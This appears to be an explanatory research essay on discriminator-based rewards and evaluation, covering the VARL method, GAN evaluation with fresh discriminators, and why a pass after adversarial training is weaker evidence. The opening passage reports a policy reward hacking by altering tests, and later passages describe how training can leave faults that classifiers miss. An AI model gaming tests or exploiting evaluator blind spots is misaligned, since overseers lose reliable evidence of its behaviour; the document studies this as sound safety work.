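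With VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 of training and then fell back to nearly zero. The researchers think it fell because the discriminator learned to recognise hacked outputs as the model's once hacking became common. VARL multiplies the two rewards. When the researchers added them instead, a hacked output still earned the verifier's part of the reward, and the method did much worse on this task.

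This is strong evidence that a discriminator can suppress a fault, but the conditions were favourable. The discriminator received both files, so its representation included the altered test, and 90% of the demonstrations didn't hack. A policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would still have hacked 10% of the time. The trained policy may have ended at 1% because hacks had become too rare in its output for training to reinforce them again. Damani and colleagues caution that their method won't always prevent reward hacking.

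When they gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. So they gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality instead. They also stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs was at least 80%. In the screwdriver example, this would be like hiding the paint from the discriminator and limiting how much it can learn. These changes make training feasible, but the policy gets no feedback on anything the descriptions leave out.

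### Fresh discriminators on fresh data

If a discriminator supplied the reward during training, its failure to tell the groups apart is not independent evidence that they match. Training favoured answers that scored well with that discriminator, so testing on new prompts doesn't make the comparison fair. Lopez-Paz and Oquab add that a GAN's discriminator may have overfitted to artefacts of its own generator, which would make it a poor test of anything else.

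Their solution is to keep some real examples out of training and use them later, with newly generated items, to train and test a new discriminator. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) also describes this method. If the new discriminator beats chance, the real and generated items differ, whatever the original discriminator's score was.

A fresh discriminator can also reveal memorisation. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network, an "independent critic", to tell generated faces from real faces that the generator had never seen. They then used it to measure how far the generated faces were from the training images and from a third set of real faces. The generated faces were much closer to the training images, so the generator had overfitted.

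Training a model against one kind of discriminator doesn't necessarily bias new discriminators of that kind in its favour. In *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, Im, Ma and colleagues (2018) trained three types of GAN, each with a different measure of distance from the real images, then evaluated them all with newly trained discriminators. On handwritten digits, one type scored best even on the measure used to train another. But these were small image generators, and a language model under strong optimisation may behave differently.

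A newly trained discriminator can have the same blind spots as the old one. Danihelka and colleagues trained some image generators as GANs and others by maximum likelihood, which makes the training images as probable as possible. The GAN-trained generators produced more coherent faces, but they assigned real faces a lower probability density than a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely. The researchers suggest that detecting the fault in the generated pixels may take a more powerful discriminator. They found the problem only because their generators could calculate exact probabilities.

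Suppose a policy has ten faults, and classifiers that use a certain text embedding can detect eight of them. The policy would fail a test with such a classifier before adversarial training. Training might remove those eight faults and leave the other two, and the policy would then pass a test with a newly trained classifier on the same embedding. A pass is therefore weaker evidence after adversarial training than before, even with new data. The tester should change the representation as well as the discriminator. Damani and colleagues did something like this for their stories. They had GPT-5.5 label 15 features, such as genre, pacing and type of ending, and compared how often each label occurred. VARL's stories were closer to human ones on these features than RLVR's were. These features overlapped with the descriptions used in training, so a check on something the descriptions omitted, such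 as plagiarism, would be more independent.
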